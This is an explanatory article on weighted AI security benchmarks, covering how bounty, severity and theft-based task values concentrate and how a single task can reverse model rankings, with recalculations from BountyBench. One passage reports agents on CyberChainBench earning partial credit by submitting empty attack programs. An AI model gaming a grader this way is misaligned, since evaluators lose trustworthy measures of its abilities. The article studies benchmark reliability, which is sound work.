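# Heavy-tailed task values and unstable model rankings in weighted security benchmarks

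## What do weighted security benchmarks measure?

A security benchmark is a fixed set of test problems about software weaknesses. Researchers record which problems an AI system solves and publish a score, which readers use to compare systems. Many benchmarks count every problem equally. A weighted benchmark gives each problem a weight based on how dangerous the weakness is, what a company paid the person who reported it, or how much money a thief could steal through it, then adds up the weights of the problems the system solves. These weights differ enormously, so one or two problems can supply most of a system's total and determine its rank.

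### Tasks and how evaluators check them

These weaknesses are called vulnerabilities. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines one as a weakness in a system that a source of threat could exploit or trigger. The *Vulnerability* page from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of such flaws, lists causes beyond programming mistakes, including configuration, design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems. Some vulnerabilities are mundane. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes one in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, that let one user delete another user's project because the code never checked permissions.

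*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) divides the life cycle of a vulnerability into discovery, proof of concept and remediation. A proof of concept is an input that reliably demonstrates the flaw, and remediation means patching the code to remove it. Benchmarks set tasks at any of these stages, so a single vulnerability can supply several tasks. BountyBench, for example, draws 120 tasks from 40 vulnerabilities.

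The AI system attempting the tasks is usually an agent, meaning a language model connected to a computer. The model issues a command, the computer runs it inside an isolated copy of the target software, and the model reads the output and chooses its next command. This repeats until the agent submits an answer or reaches its limit. The limit was 50 model calls for some agents in BountyBench, and it is 60 minutes in SCONE-bench, a blockchain-program benchmark by Xiao, Killian and colleagues.

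An agent's claim of success is poor evidence, so evaluators prefer to run its output and look at the result. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 historical vulnerabilities from open-source projects. In the main task, the agent reads a description of a vulnerability and must write a proof of concept, which is an input that triggers it. The evaluators run this input on two versions of the program, from just before and just after the developers patched the flaw. Both versions contain sanitizers, which are checks that crash a program when it does something unsafe, such as reading memory it should not access. The agent has solved the task if the older version crashes and the newer one does not. The crash shows that the input triggers some flaw, and its absence after the patch links the input to the flaw that the patch removed.

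For patching tasks, the evaluators in BountyBench apply the agent's patch, check that the software still works normally, and then run a known attack, which must now fail.

Execution checks are reliable only if they test the right condition. *CyberChainBench* (2026), another benchmark of blockchain programs, at first gave 0.3 of a point to any attack code that compiled. Agents collected these points by submitting empty programs, so the benchmark now gives points only to code that extracts measurable value.

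Some tasks, such as writing an audit report that lists the flaws in a body of code, produce nothing that can be run, so a person or a model has to read the output. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) describes how EVMbench, a benchmark that OpenAI built with the investment firm Paradigm, grades each type of task. A second language model compares audit reports with the list of known flaws, while patches are graded by automated tests and attacks by changes in account balances.

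The definition of success also includes the number of attempts allowed. In *CWE-bench* (2026), a set of 250 auditing and repair tasks, the best agent (Claude Opus 5.5) solves 67% of tasks with one attempt at each and 79% when one success in four attempts is enough. A score is hard to compare with others unless the number of attempts is reported.

### Three scores from one set of results

Suppose a benchmark has *n* tasks. For task *i*, let *sᵢ* be 1 if the model solved it and 0 if not, and let *wᵢ* be the task's value, or weight. The same list of successes and failures then yields three scores.

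The **unweighted success rate** is the share of tasks solved, with every task counted equally:

> *U* = (*s₁* + *s₂* + … + *sₙ*) / *n*

The **weighted total** is the sum of the values of the tasks the model solved, in points or in dollars:

> *T* = *w₁s₁* + *w₂s₂* + … + *wₙsₙ*

The **weighted share** is that total divided by the summed value of all tasks:

> *S* = *T* / (*w₁* + *w₂* + … + *wₙ*)

CyberGym and CWE-bench report *U*. BountyBench reports both *U* and *T*. If every model attempts the same tasks and the values are fixed, *T* and *S* rank the models identically, since the denominator of *S* is the same for all of them. The share *S* is easier to interpret, because a total of $10,000 is about 83% of the value of a $12,000 benchmark but 1% of the value of a $1 million benchmark.

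A little rearranging shows how the weighted share relates to the success rate:

> *S* = *U* × (average value of the tasks the model solved) / (average value of all tasks)

If all the values are equal, the fraction is 1 and the two scores are the same. Otherwise, the weighted share is the success rate scaled up or down depending on how valuable the model's solved tasks were. A model can raise its weighted share by solving more tasks or by solving more valuable ones, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

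### Where the values come from

Evaluators take task values from four places.

*Severity points* turn a danger rating into a number. The usual rating is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) labels scores of 0.1–3.9 as low, 4.0–6.9 as medium, 7.0–8.9 as high and 9.0–10.0 as critical.

Organisations pay *bug bounties* to outside researchers who report flaws in their software. The awards in BountyBench range from $10 to $30,485.

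*Audit-contest awards* come from competitions in which many researchers search the same code for a share of a prize pool. *On the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) describes how this works at Code4rena, which has hosted more than 450 such audits. Independent judges validate the findings, and the platform then publishes them with a severity class. *Shuttle* (2026) reports that 896 researchers submitted to one recent contest with a $50,000 pool, on a different platform that it does not name. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) explains that EVMbench uses awards of this kind. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) tests newer agents on the same benchmark and still lists the dollar award beside the detection results.

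A benchmark can measure *funds taken in simulation* because smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain, hold and move money without human involvement. SCONE-bench runs the agent's attack on a private copy of the blockchain, requires a gain of at least 0.1 units of the chain's own currency, and converts the gain to dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the historical theft.

Benchmarks that use severity points, bounties or contest awards fix each task's value before any model runs, so every model that solves the task earns the same amount. In simulated theft, the agent's own run determines the value. On one SCONE-bench task, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, although a success rate would record one success for each. *wᵢ* therefore depends on the model as well as the task. The weighted share also loses its natural denominator, because nobody knows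 the most that an agent could have taken. CyberChainBench avoids this problem by dividing the agent's profit by a reference profit and capping the result at 1, but a rich target can then earn no more credit than a poor one, and the score no longer measures money.

Values fixed in advance can still be somewhat arbitrary. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) awards 3 points for a low-severity flaw, 15 for medium, 30 for high and 50 for critical. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) awards 2, 3, 5 and 8 for the same classes. A critical flaw is therefore worth almost seventeen low-severity ones on the first scale and four on the second. Conde and colleagues acknowledge that their mapping is only one possible choice. Market prices look less arbitrary, but *Demystifying the Mythos or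 Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) cautions that reward programmes do not measure the full value of a vulnerability.

### Why weight at all?

The basic objection to counting flaws is that it treats a trivial flaw and a catastrophic one alike. Lin and colleagues asked ten security professionals and several AI agents to carry out a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) on a university network of about 8,000 machines. One professional reported 13 valid flaws and had a severity score of 44. Another reported eight and scored 45, and a third reported 13 and scored 64. A count would put the first professional well ahead of the second, despite their similar severity scores, and level with the third, despite a 20-point gap. Lin and colleagues justify using weights that rise with severity by pointing to bug bounties, which pay disproportionately more for critical flaws.

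Conde and colleagues add severity to their measures for a similar reason, to distinguish agents that find high-impact flaws from agents that mainly find minor ones. In their tests of AI agents, Claude Code had the best F-score, which combines the share of known flaws found with the share of reports that were correct. PentAGI, an open-source agent, had the best severity score. The weights explain only part of this difference, because PentAGI also produced the most false reports. These lower an F-score but don't affect the severity score, which counts only confirmed flaws.

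What a benchmark should measure also depends on who will use the result. Halder, Saxena and colleagues (2026) argue in *SecLens* that a company's head of security mostly wants to know whether a model misses critical vulnerabilities, while a head of engineering worries more about false alarms, and that a single aggregate score serves neither well. Xiao and colleagues focus on attackers, who care how much money they can extract. On this view, a benchmark meant to inform policymakers about risk should count money too.

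The case for some kind of weighting has probably grown stronger as the number of vulnerabilities has risen. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, find that the number publicly disclosed more than doubled in 2026. People who cannot deal with every report at once have good reason to ask which ones are serious. But *SoK* also finds that a growing share of the new vulnerabilities are rated critical or high, which makes those ratings less useful for choosing between them.

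A model can earn a high weighted score by completing easy tasks that happen to be valuable. Xiao and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between the complexity of a contract's code and the money an exploit of it yielded, which depended mainly on how much the contract held at the time. *MobileCybench* (2026) objects more generally to relying on a success rate, and argues that an evaluation should record which vulnerabilities an agent finds, in which applications and with what level of access. A weighted rate still omits these details because it is a single number.

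### An invented benchmark of 40 tasks

A hypothetical example shows how the scores can disagree. Two models attempt all 40 tasks in a benchmark, and each task has a value fixed in advance. Thirty small tasks are worth $200 each, nine medium tasks are worth $1,000 each, and one large task is worth $15,000.

| Tasks | Number | Value of each | Combined value | Solved by Model A | Solved by Model B |
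|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small | 30 | $200 | $6,000 | 24 | 12 |
| Medium | 9 | $1,000 | $9,000 | 6 | 4 |
| Large | 1 | $15,000 | $15,000 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 40 | | $30,000 | 30 | 17 |

Model A solves 30 of the 40 tasks, an unweighted success rate of 75%. It solves 24 tasks worth $200 each and 6 worth $1,000 each, for a weighted total of $10,800 and a weighted share of 36%.

Model B solves 17 tasks, or 42.5%. It earns $2,400 from the small tasks, $4,000 from the medium ones and $15,000 from the large one. That makes $21,400, a weighted share of about 71%.

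The average task on this benchmark is worth $750. The tasks Model A solved are worth $360 on average, so its weighted share is a little under half its success rate. The tasks Model B solved are worth about $1,259 on average, so its weighted share is well above its success rate. Model A leads on the unweighted score by 32.5 percentage points, but Model B leads on the weighted total by $10,600, less than the $15,000 it earned from a single task.

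## How unequal are the values of security tasks?

One task supplied half the value of the invented benchmark. Losses from real vulnerabilities can be just as unequal. Evaluators can measure this inequality with a few simple statistics, computed from the task values alone before they test any model.

### Measuring concentration

The **top share** is the most valuable task's fraction of the total value. In the invented benchmark, it is $15,000 out of $30,000, or 50%. The share can also be calculated for several top tasks together, and the ten most valuable account for 80% of the total.

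The top share ignores how the other tasks divide what is left. The **effective number of tasks**, *N*, uses every weight:

> *N* = (*w₁* + *w₂* + … + *wₙ*)² / (*w₁*² + *w₂*² + … + *wₙ*²)

*N* is the number of equally weighted tasks that would give the same precision as the weighted benchmark, assuming that results on different tasks are independent and equally variable. It is 40 when 40 tasks have equal weights, and 1 when one task has all the weight.

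For the invented benchmark, the numerator is 30,000², or 900 million. The denominator is 235.2 million, of which the 30 small tasks contribute 1.2 million, the nine medium tasks 9 million and the large task 225 million. The effective number is therefore about 3.8, so a weighted score on these 40 tasks is roughly as precise as an unweighted score on four. The number is so low because the large task has 50% of the value but, after squaring, makes up 96% of the denominator. Without it, the other 39 tasks have an effective number of about 22.

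The top share also limits the effective number. If the top share is *p*, the effective number must lie between 1/*p* and 1/*p*², so a top share of 50% puts it between 2 and 4, whatever the other weights are. These bounds are useful when a source publishes only a total and its largest component.

Adding more tasks brings in more small values, which dilute the large task, but also more chances of drawing another huge value. Which effect is stronger depends on how quickly values become rarer as they get larger.

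### Lognormals and power laws

A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are common enough for a few of them to make up much of the sum. Two families of heavy-tailed distributions appear often in research on losses and prices.

A quantity is **lognormal** if its logarithm follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The product of many independent factors tends to be lognormal, because its logarithm is the sum of the factors' logarithms, and sums of many independent terms tend towards a bell curve.

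A **power law**, or Pareto distribution, has a simpler formula. Above some minimum value *m*, the probability that a value exceeds *x* is

> P(*X* > *x*) = (*m* / *x*)^α

The number α is the **tail exponent**, and smaller exponents mean heavier tails. When *x* increases tenfold, the number of values above it falls to one tenth if α is 1, but to just under a third if α is 0.5.

The mean is infinite for any exponent α of 1 or less. We can see why by dividing the values into bands of $1,000 to $10,000, $10,000 to $100,000, and so on. Values in each band are ten times as large as those in the band below but 10^α times rarer, so the band contributes 10^(1−α) times as much to the mean. With an exponent of 1.5, each band adds about a third as much as the one below, so the mean is finite. With an exponent of 0.7, each band adds about twice as much as the one below, so the sum grows without limit.

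The variance depends on squared values, so the corresponding factor is 10^(2−α), and the variance is infinite when α is 2 or less. A power law with α between 1 and 2 therefore has a finite mean but an infinite variance. A lognormal has a finite mean and variance however wide it is.

Any list of 40 dollar values has a finite average. An infinite mean or variance describes what happens as the list grows. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) describes a check that tracks the ratio of the largest value to the sum as observations accumulate. This ratio is the top share, and it falls towards zero if the mean is finite. The same check on squared values tests for a finite variance. If the variance is infinite and the mean is finite, doubling the number of tasks in a benchmark less than doubles the effective number of tasks in the long run.

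### Why 40 tasks can't settle which family it is

Suppose task values follow a lognormal with a median of $1,000 and a 95th percentile of about $51,800. A power law with an exponent of 0.72 can match it at the 80th and 95th percentiles. At the 97.5th percentile, roughly where the largest of 40 values tends to fall, the lognormal gives $110,000 and the power law $136,000. With only one sample of 40 values, nobody could tell the two distributions apart. But at the 99.9th percentile, the lognormal gives $1.7 million and the power law $11.9 million. The lognormal has a mean of about $18,000, while the power law's mean is infinite.

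Real data are harder to work with than this example. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) notes that most power laws hold only above some minimum value, which researchers must estimate, and that the few observations in the tail fluctuate widely. *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) warns that lognormal data can also look straight over part of their range on a plot with logarithmic axes, so a straight line is weak evidence of a power law. *Are human interactivity times lognormal?* (2016) found a statistical preference for the power law in one dataset about people adding friends online, but that dataset had 7.2 million points, whereas a 40-task benchmark has only four tasks in its tail if the tail is the top tenth.

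### Losses from cryptocurrency thefts

The best data on heavy tails in this area come from thefts. *Pricing the DeFi Tail* (Bundi, 2026) merged seven public lists of losses in decentralised finance (DeFi), financial services that run on smart contracts. The merged list has 1,075 losses between February 2020 and May 2026, totalling $9.45 billion. The median loss is $0.50 million and the mean is $8.79 million, almost 18 times as large. The largest loss, from a service called Ronin, is $624 million.

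Ronin accounts for only 6.6% of the total, which puts the effective number of losses between 15 and 229. But the list is much longer than most benchmarks. A random sample of 40 losses would include Ronin about once in 27 draws. If it did, and the other 39 losses were of average size, Ronin would supply about two-thirds of the benchmark's value.

Other datasets show similar concentration. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, study 601 technical exploits that caused $9.60 billion in losses and find that fewer than 50 of them account for about 80% of that amount. The concentration depends on which incidents are included. Their full list of 705 incidents includes ten economic collapses, such as those of Terra/Luna and FTX, that together cost $61.8 billion, or 78% of the full list's losses.

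Elem and Talmon also fit a power law with an exponent of about 1.33, but this number is less reliable than the simple count. They take a p-value below 0.001 on a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test as confirmation of the fit. The test measures the largest gap between the fitted curve and the data, so a small p-value normally counts against the fit. They don't state whether 1.33 is the tail exponent as defined above or the exponent of the density curve, which is larger by one. If it is the density exponent, the tail exponent would be 0.33 and the mean would be infinite.

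Losses in a single year can be even more concentrated. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise* (2025) reports figures from Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis firm, in which one hack, of the exchange Bybit, accounted for about 44% of the $3.41 billion stolen between January and early December. The three largest hacks made up 69% of losses from services such as exchanges. Fortune's *north korea stole a record amount of crypto* (2025) puts Bybit's share slightly lower, at about 40% of the year's total. Either share implies that the effective number of thefts was at most about six, even though Fortune mentions 158,000 compromises of personal wallets. PYMNTS's *Crypto Thefts Reached $3.4 Billion in 2025* quotes Chainalysis as saying that 2025 was the first year in which the largest hack was more than 1,000 times the median.

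Even the average is unstable in data like these. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026), which covers 218 incidents, warns that the mean loss is unreliable for any category that contains a catastrophe. Its 22 thefts from bridges (services that move assets between blockchains) have a mean loss of $109 million, while Bundi's 61 bridge losses have a mean of $53 million and a median of $2.9 million. The means probably differ because the lists include different numbers of small incidents.

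Bundi fits the tails separately for each type of service. The method fits a generalised Pareto distribution to only the losses above a threshold. When the distribution's shape parameter ξ is positive, the tail exponent is 1/ξ.

| Type of service | Losses | Losses above threshold | ξ (95% interval) | Tail exponent (1/ξ) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bridges | 61 | 20 | 1.87 (0.58 to 3.18) | 0.53 |
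| Other | 121 | 24 | 1.58 (0.54 to 2.63) | 0.63 |
| Derivatives | 71 | 25 | 1.45 (0.42 to 2.38) | 0.69 |
| Lending | 207 | 21 | 0.75 (−0.28 to 1.50) | 1.33 |
| Decentralised exchanges | 341 | 51 | 0.72 (0.18 to 1.15) | 1.39 |
| Stablecoins | 52 | 21 | 0.65 (−0.39 to 1.33) | 1.54 |
| Yield products | 222 | 23 | 0.61 (−0.22 to 1.24) | 1.64 |

The point estimates of ξ imply an infinite variance for all seven types of service and an infinite mean for three, but these estimates are uncertain. All seven intervals include ξ = 1, the boundary between finite and infinite means, and only the intervals for bridges and "other" rule out a finite variance. When Bundi removes the largest lending loss, ξ for lending falls from 0.75 to 0.35 and the tail exponent rises from 1.33 to about 2.9, so the estimated variance is finite only without that theft. Bundi also compares the Pareto fit with a lognormal fit,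 and the test can't distinguish between them for any type of service.

The infinite means can't be true either, because a thief can take no more than a contract holds. Without this limit, Bundi's model predicts that in the worst year in a thousand, bridges would lose 673 times the money they hold, compared with 32.5% of it when the limit is applied. It's reasonable to conclude that theft losses are very heavy-tailed across the observed range, but that the exact exponent is unknown.

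### Bug bounties

There is less evidence about the sizes of bounties. The largest award in BountyBench is about 3,000 times the smallest, but that is only one benchmark. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) uses rewards from 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with outside researchers. It reports a power law with an exponent of 1.63 for the number of bounties each researcher earns in a programme, not for the amount each bounty pays, so an evaluator can't use that exponent as the tail exponent of task values.

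In their data, payouts do rise as a programme goes on. A programme's cumulative payout grows as the 1.27th power of the number of bugs found, which would make the hundredth bounty worth about 4.4 times the first. That increase is modest beside a 3,000-fold range, so most of the variation must come from something else.

Maillart and colleagues also propose a model of how escalating rewards could produce a power law. In its simplest form, a researcher who has found one bug finds another with probability β, and each reward is Λ times the previous one. The probability of getting *k* steps further is β^*k*, and the reward at that point is Λ^*k* times the original. The probability of reaching a reward therefore falls with its size as a power law with exponent |ln β| / ln Λ. If β is one half and rewards grow by 50% each time, the exponent is 1.7. If rewards double instead, the exponent is 1 and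 the expected reward is infinite. The growth they measured is far slower than in either example, so the model is better evidence that escalating rewards could create a heavy tail than that they do.

Bounties, unlike thefts, are also limited by what companies choose to pay. Programme managers grade the reports and decide the payments, according to *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023). Managers have budgets, and few companies will pay for a flaw in proportion to all the damage it could do. The largest bounties therefore probably don't stand as far above the typical bounty as the largest thefts do above the typical theft.

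### Why prices spread over orders of magnitude

The size of the target explains much of the spread in task values, as Xiao and colleagues found for smart contracts. The same programming mistake is worth far more in a contract that holds $100 million than in one that holds $1,000.

In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) find that the number of personal records exposed in data breaches has a tail exponent of 0.7, give or take 0.1. Their explanation is that organisation sizes follow Zipf's law, a power law with an exponent of about 1, and that the largest possible breach grows roughly as the organisation's size to the power 1.3. If losses scaled exactly in this way, their exponent would be 1/1.3, or about 0.77, which is within the margin of error. This lower exponent means that losses have a heavier tail than organisation sizes.

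Values spread further because they are products of several factors. The proceeds of a theft are roughly the amount a contract holds, times the fraction the flaw exposes, times the price of the asset that day. If each factor can vary tenfold, the product can vary a thousandfold. This multiplication also makes a lognormal distribution a reasonable alternative to the power law here.

The spread also changes over time. Bundi notes that DeFi losses have become less frequent since an early wave of scams, while severe losses have shifted towards larger and more concentrated targets. A benchmark that draws on 2021 thefts may therefore have a different top share from one that draws on 2025 thefts, even if both use the same selection rules.

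### Severity scores

CVSS scores can't vary this much, because the scale stops at 10. For one task with a score of 10 to account for half the value of a 40-task benchmark, the other 39 would have to average less than 0.26.

In practice, scores bunch near the top of the scale, so as weights they barely distinguish one serious flaw from another. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) considers an organisation that can examine only the top 5% of new vulnerabilities. It could examine 1,919 of those published between mid-March and the end of December 2025, and 1,678 of these places had to go to vulnerabilities that scored exactly 9.8. In the first quarter of 2026, 1,434 of 15,141 vulnerabilities scored 9.8 and only 169 scored higher.

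Evaluators can restore some of the inequality by converting scores to points. Conde and colleagues, most of whom work at the security company Ethiack, use this conversion in their protocol for testing penetration-testing agents:

| CVSS score | Severity | Points | Equivalent number of low-severity findings |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 0.0 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1–3.9 | Low | 3 | 1 |
| 4.0–6.9 | Medium | 15 | 5 |
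| 7.0–8.9 | High | 30 | 10 |
| 9.0–10.0 | Critical | 50 | 16.7 |

On the raw scale, three flaws with scores of 3.9 outweigh any single critical flaw, but after conversion to points it takes 17. The conversion also creates jumps at the edges of the bands. A flaw scored 4.0 gets five times as many points as one scored 3.9, but the same number as one scored 6.9.

Different weights can make the same 40 tasks look like very different benchmarks. Suppose the small tasks in the invented benchmark are low-severity flaws with a CVSS score of 3.0, the medium tasks score 6.0, and the large task is a critical flaw with a score of 9.8. The table also includes the 2-to-8-point scale that Lin and colleagues used for their university network.

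| Weighting | Small task | Medium task | Large task | Top share | Effective number |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5% | 40 |
| Raw CVSS score | 3.0 | 6.0 | 9.8 | 6.4% | 34.3 |
| Lin and colleagues' points | 2 | 3 | 8 | 8.4% | 34.1 |
| Conde and colleagues' points | 3 | 15 | 50 | 18.2% | 15.8 |
| Dollars | $200 | $1,000 | $15,000 | 50% | 3.8 |

Conde and colleagues' scale cuts the effective number by more than half, but it also limits how low that number can go. If all 40 tasks rate at least "low", the worst case is two critical flaws and 38 low-severity ones, which gives an effective number of about 8.6. Dollar values set no such limit, so a single large enough theft can push the effective number of any benchmark close to 1.

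## How can one task reverse a ranking of models?

One task can cause a **rank reversal**, a change in which of two models is ahead, only if the leader alone solved it and it is worth more than the leader's margin. If both models solve the most valuable task, or both fail it, the task adds the same amount to each total and the gap doesn't change, so concentrated weights can't change a ranking by themselves.

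### The condition for a reversal

Suppose Model A leads Model B. Let *aᵢ* be 1 if A solved task *i* and 0 if not, and define *bᵢ* in the same way for B. A's lead, *D*, is the difference between the two weighted totals:

> *D* = *w₁*(*a₁* − *b₁*) + *w₂*(*a₂* − *b₂*) + … + *wₙ*(*aₙ* − *bₙ*)

A task adds its value to the lead if only A solved it and subtracts its value if only B solved it. It adds nothing if the two models had the same result. Removing a task deletes its term from the sum. If only A solved task *k*, the lead without it is *D* − *wₖ*, so B moves ahead when

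> *wₖ* > *D*

If the two are equal, the models tie. The same condition applies to the weighted share.

In the invented benchmark, Model B leads by $10,600 and is the only model to solve the $15,000 task. Removing that task puts Model A ahead by $4,400.

An unweighted ranking is much harder to reverse. Every task counts as 1, so a model that is ahead leads by at least 1, and removing one task can produce a tie but never a reversal. In the invented benchmark, Model A has an unweighted lead of 13 tasks, so reversing the ranking would require removing 14 tasks.

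A **leave-one-out check** applies the condition to a whole benchmark by recomputing the scores with each task removed in turn. It takes very little compute because evaluators can reuse their existing results without running any model again.

### Finding the smallest set of tasks

When no single task is worth more than the lead, several tasks together may be. There is no need to try every combination:

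1. List the tasks that only the leader solved.
2. Sort them from most to least valuable.
3. Remove them in that order until their combined value exceeds the lead.

Suppose model A leads by $500 and solved four tasks that no other model solved, worth $300, $250, $100 and $50. Removing the first two takes $550 from A's total, so A falls behind the second-place model.

This procedure always finds the smallest possible set. Removing a task shrinks A's lead only if A alone solved it, so the smallest set contains only such tasks. For any number k, no k of these tasks are worth more in total than the k most valuable.

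If A solved every task that B solved, removing tasks can't put B ahead, whatever prices the evaluators put on the rest. Even removing every task that only A solved would leave the two models tied.

### Research on dropping a few data points

Statisticians have asked the same question about other kinds of results. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, look for the smallest share of a dataset whose removal would change a study's conclusion, for example by turning a positive effect negative. Trying every subset is impractical because, with 400 observations and one second per analysis, checking just the sets of four would take more than 33 years.

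Their method estimates each observation's influence, which is how fast the result changes as that observation's weight in the analysis changes. The result after dropping some observations is then roughly

> original result − sum of the dropped observations' influences

The method sorts the observations by influence and drops the most influential first. Rerunning the analysis without them shows whether the conclusion changes. The influence formula is approximate because an observation's effect usually depends on which others remain. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), which uses the same approach, notes that it works best when few data points are dropped. For a weighted total, the formula is exact because task *i* contributes *wᵢ*(*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*) to A's lead regardless of the other tasks, so sorting gives the smallest set of tasks whose removal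 reverses the ranking.

Some published findings depend on very little data. Broderick and colleagues found that, in a study of small loans in Mexico, one observation out of 16,500 determined the sign of the estimated effect on household profit. Other results survived the removal of 5% or even 10% of the data. Neither small standard errors nor a large sample guaranteed robustness, because sensitivity to removing data depends on the size of the effect relative to the noise.

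Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to model leaderboards. One was Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard fits a Bradley–Terry model to these votes. This gives each language model a score θ and assumes that model *i* beats model *j* with probability

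> 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Dropping 2 of 57,477 votes changed the top-ranked model from one version of GPT-4 to another. Both votes were losses by one of these versions to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Dropping three votes changed which models were in the top five.

MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions, was less sensitive. Huang and colleagues found that removing 92 of its 3,355 human judgements changed its top model. Their search is approximate and can miss a smaller set, so 92 is an upper limit on the number needed. They suggest that MT-bench's expert judges and better questions may explain the difference.

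Votes on Chatbot Arena have similar weights, so a tiny number of them can change the order of the top models only when those models are nearly tied. On a weighted benchmark, even a large lead can be fragile if most of it comes from one task.

A leave-one-out check identifies the comparisons that depend on a single result, but using it doesn't require preferring the score without that result. If a benchmark measures financial impact, the most valuable task may be the one that matters most, and a score without it may be worse. Broderick and colleagues likewise advise researchers to keep fragile findings but to treat them as less likely to hold in somewhat different populations. For a security benchmark, a different population would be another selection of vulnerabilities.

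### BountyBench

BountyBench, released in May 2025, is a good test case because Zhang and colleagues published each agent's result on every task, along with 78 of the 80 bounties that serve as task values. Its 40 vulnerabilities come from 25 open-source systems, and each supplies three tasks:

- **Detect:** The agent searches the code for a vulnerability without being told what to look for, and writes an attack to demonstrate it.
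- **Exploit:** The agent reads a report of a known vulnerability and writes an attack that uses it.
- **Patch:** The agent reads about a known vulnerability and repairs the code.

Companies pay separate awards for reporting a flaw and for fixing it. Zhang and colleagues use the disclosure bounty as the value of a Detect task and the fix bounty as the value of a Patch task. They give Exploit tasks no dollar value.

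They tested eight agents, each with up to three attempts per task. Three were commercial coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI with o3-high, and Codex CLI with o4-mini. The other five were custom agents that used the same simple software with different models. All of these models are now old, so the results are useful for their arithmetic but are weak evidence about current agents.

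| Agent | Detect tasks solved | Detect total | Patch tasks solved | Patch total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Codex CLI with o4-mini | 2 | $2,400 | 36 | $14,422.25 |
| Codex CLI with o3-high | 5 | $3,720 | 36 | $14,152.25 |
| Claude Code | 2 | $1,350 | 35 | $13,862.25 |
| Custom Claude 3.7 | 2 | $1,025 | 24 | $11,284.75 |
| Custom GPT-4.1 | 0 | $0 | 20 | $4,419.75 |
| Custom DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | $125 | 20 | $4,318.75 |
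| Custom Gemini 2.5 | 1 | $1,080 | 18 | $3,832.25 |
| Custom o3-high | 0 | $0 | 14 | $3,216.25 |

The most valuable task in both the Detect and Patch rankings comes from the same vulnerability in MLflow, a tool for managing machine-learning projects. The benchmark calls it mlflow 0, and it has a disclosure bounty of $30,485 and a fix bounty of $7,621.25. Fix bounties average about a quarter of disclosure bounties, so the two sets of prices are distributed similarly. Agreement between the two rankings would therefore be weak evidence that either one is insensitive to its prices.

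The concentration figures, leave-one-out checks and break-even prices below are new calculations from the per-task results in the appendix to Zhang and colleagues' paper.

### Detect: a ranking without its largest task

The custom Gemini 2.5 agent found one vulnerability, worth $1,080, for a success rate of 2.5%. The custom Claude 3.7 agent found two, worth $900 and $125, for a success rate of 5% and a total of $1,025. Gemini 2.5 therefore ranks higher by dollar value, with a lead of $55, although it found half as many vulnerabilities. Without that one success, its total would be $0 and it would rank below Claude 3.7.

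No agent found the mlflow 0 flaw, whose disclosure bounty is more than three times the $9,700 that all eight agents earned in total. The custom GPT-4.1 agent found no flaws. If it had found this one, it would have finished first, with about eight times the actual leader's total and a success rate of 2.5%.

The 39 disclosed prices for Detect add up to $59,997, and mlflow 0, the most valuable task, accounts for about 51% of that total. The effective number of tasks is about 3.7. The published ranking compares agents on the other half of the value, of which they found only a small part.

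With so few successes, a few finds can change an agent's rank by several places. In another version of the test, Zhang and colleagues told the agents what type of weakness to look for. The custom Claude 3.7 agent rose from fifth to second with four finds worth $3,575 in total, while Gemini 2.5 fell from fourth to last with one find worth $125.

The DeepSeek-R1 agent's result in the table is uncertain because the appendix gives conflicting accounts of which flaws the agent detected. Only one of these accounts is compatible with a total that includes a $125 bounty. The agent would still be sixth under either account.

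### Patch: from fourth place to seventh

The agents did much better at patching. Each vulnerability was fixed by at least one agent, and the disclosed fix bounties add up to $14,793.50. The fix for mlflow 0 accounts for 51.5% of that total. Removing it raises the effective number of tasks from about 3.6 to about 18.5.

The totals alone show which agents patched mlflow 0. All the other tasks together are worth $7,172.25, so any agent with a higher total must have patched it. Any agent with a total below $7,621.25 can't have patched it. The top four agents all earned more than $11,000 and the bottom four all earned less than $4,500, so only the top four patched it, which the per-task results confirm.

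Without mlflow 0, the custom Claude 3.7 agent's total falls from $11,284.75 to $3,663.50, and the agent drops from fourth to seventh. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 each move up one place. Claude 3.7 had led GPT-4.1 by $6,865, which is less than the value of mlflow 0.

The custom Claude 3.7 agent ranks fourth by number of tasks patched, with or without mlflow 0. It patches 24 tasks counting mlflow 0 and 23 without it, while GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 patch 20 each. The weighted ranking also puts it fourth on the full benchmark, but not after mlflow 0 is removed.

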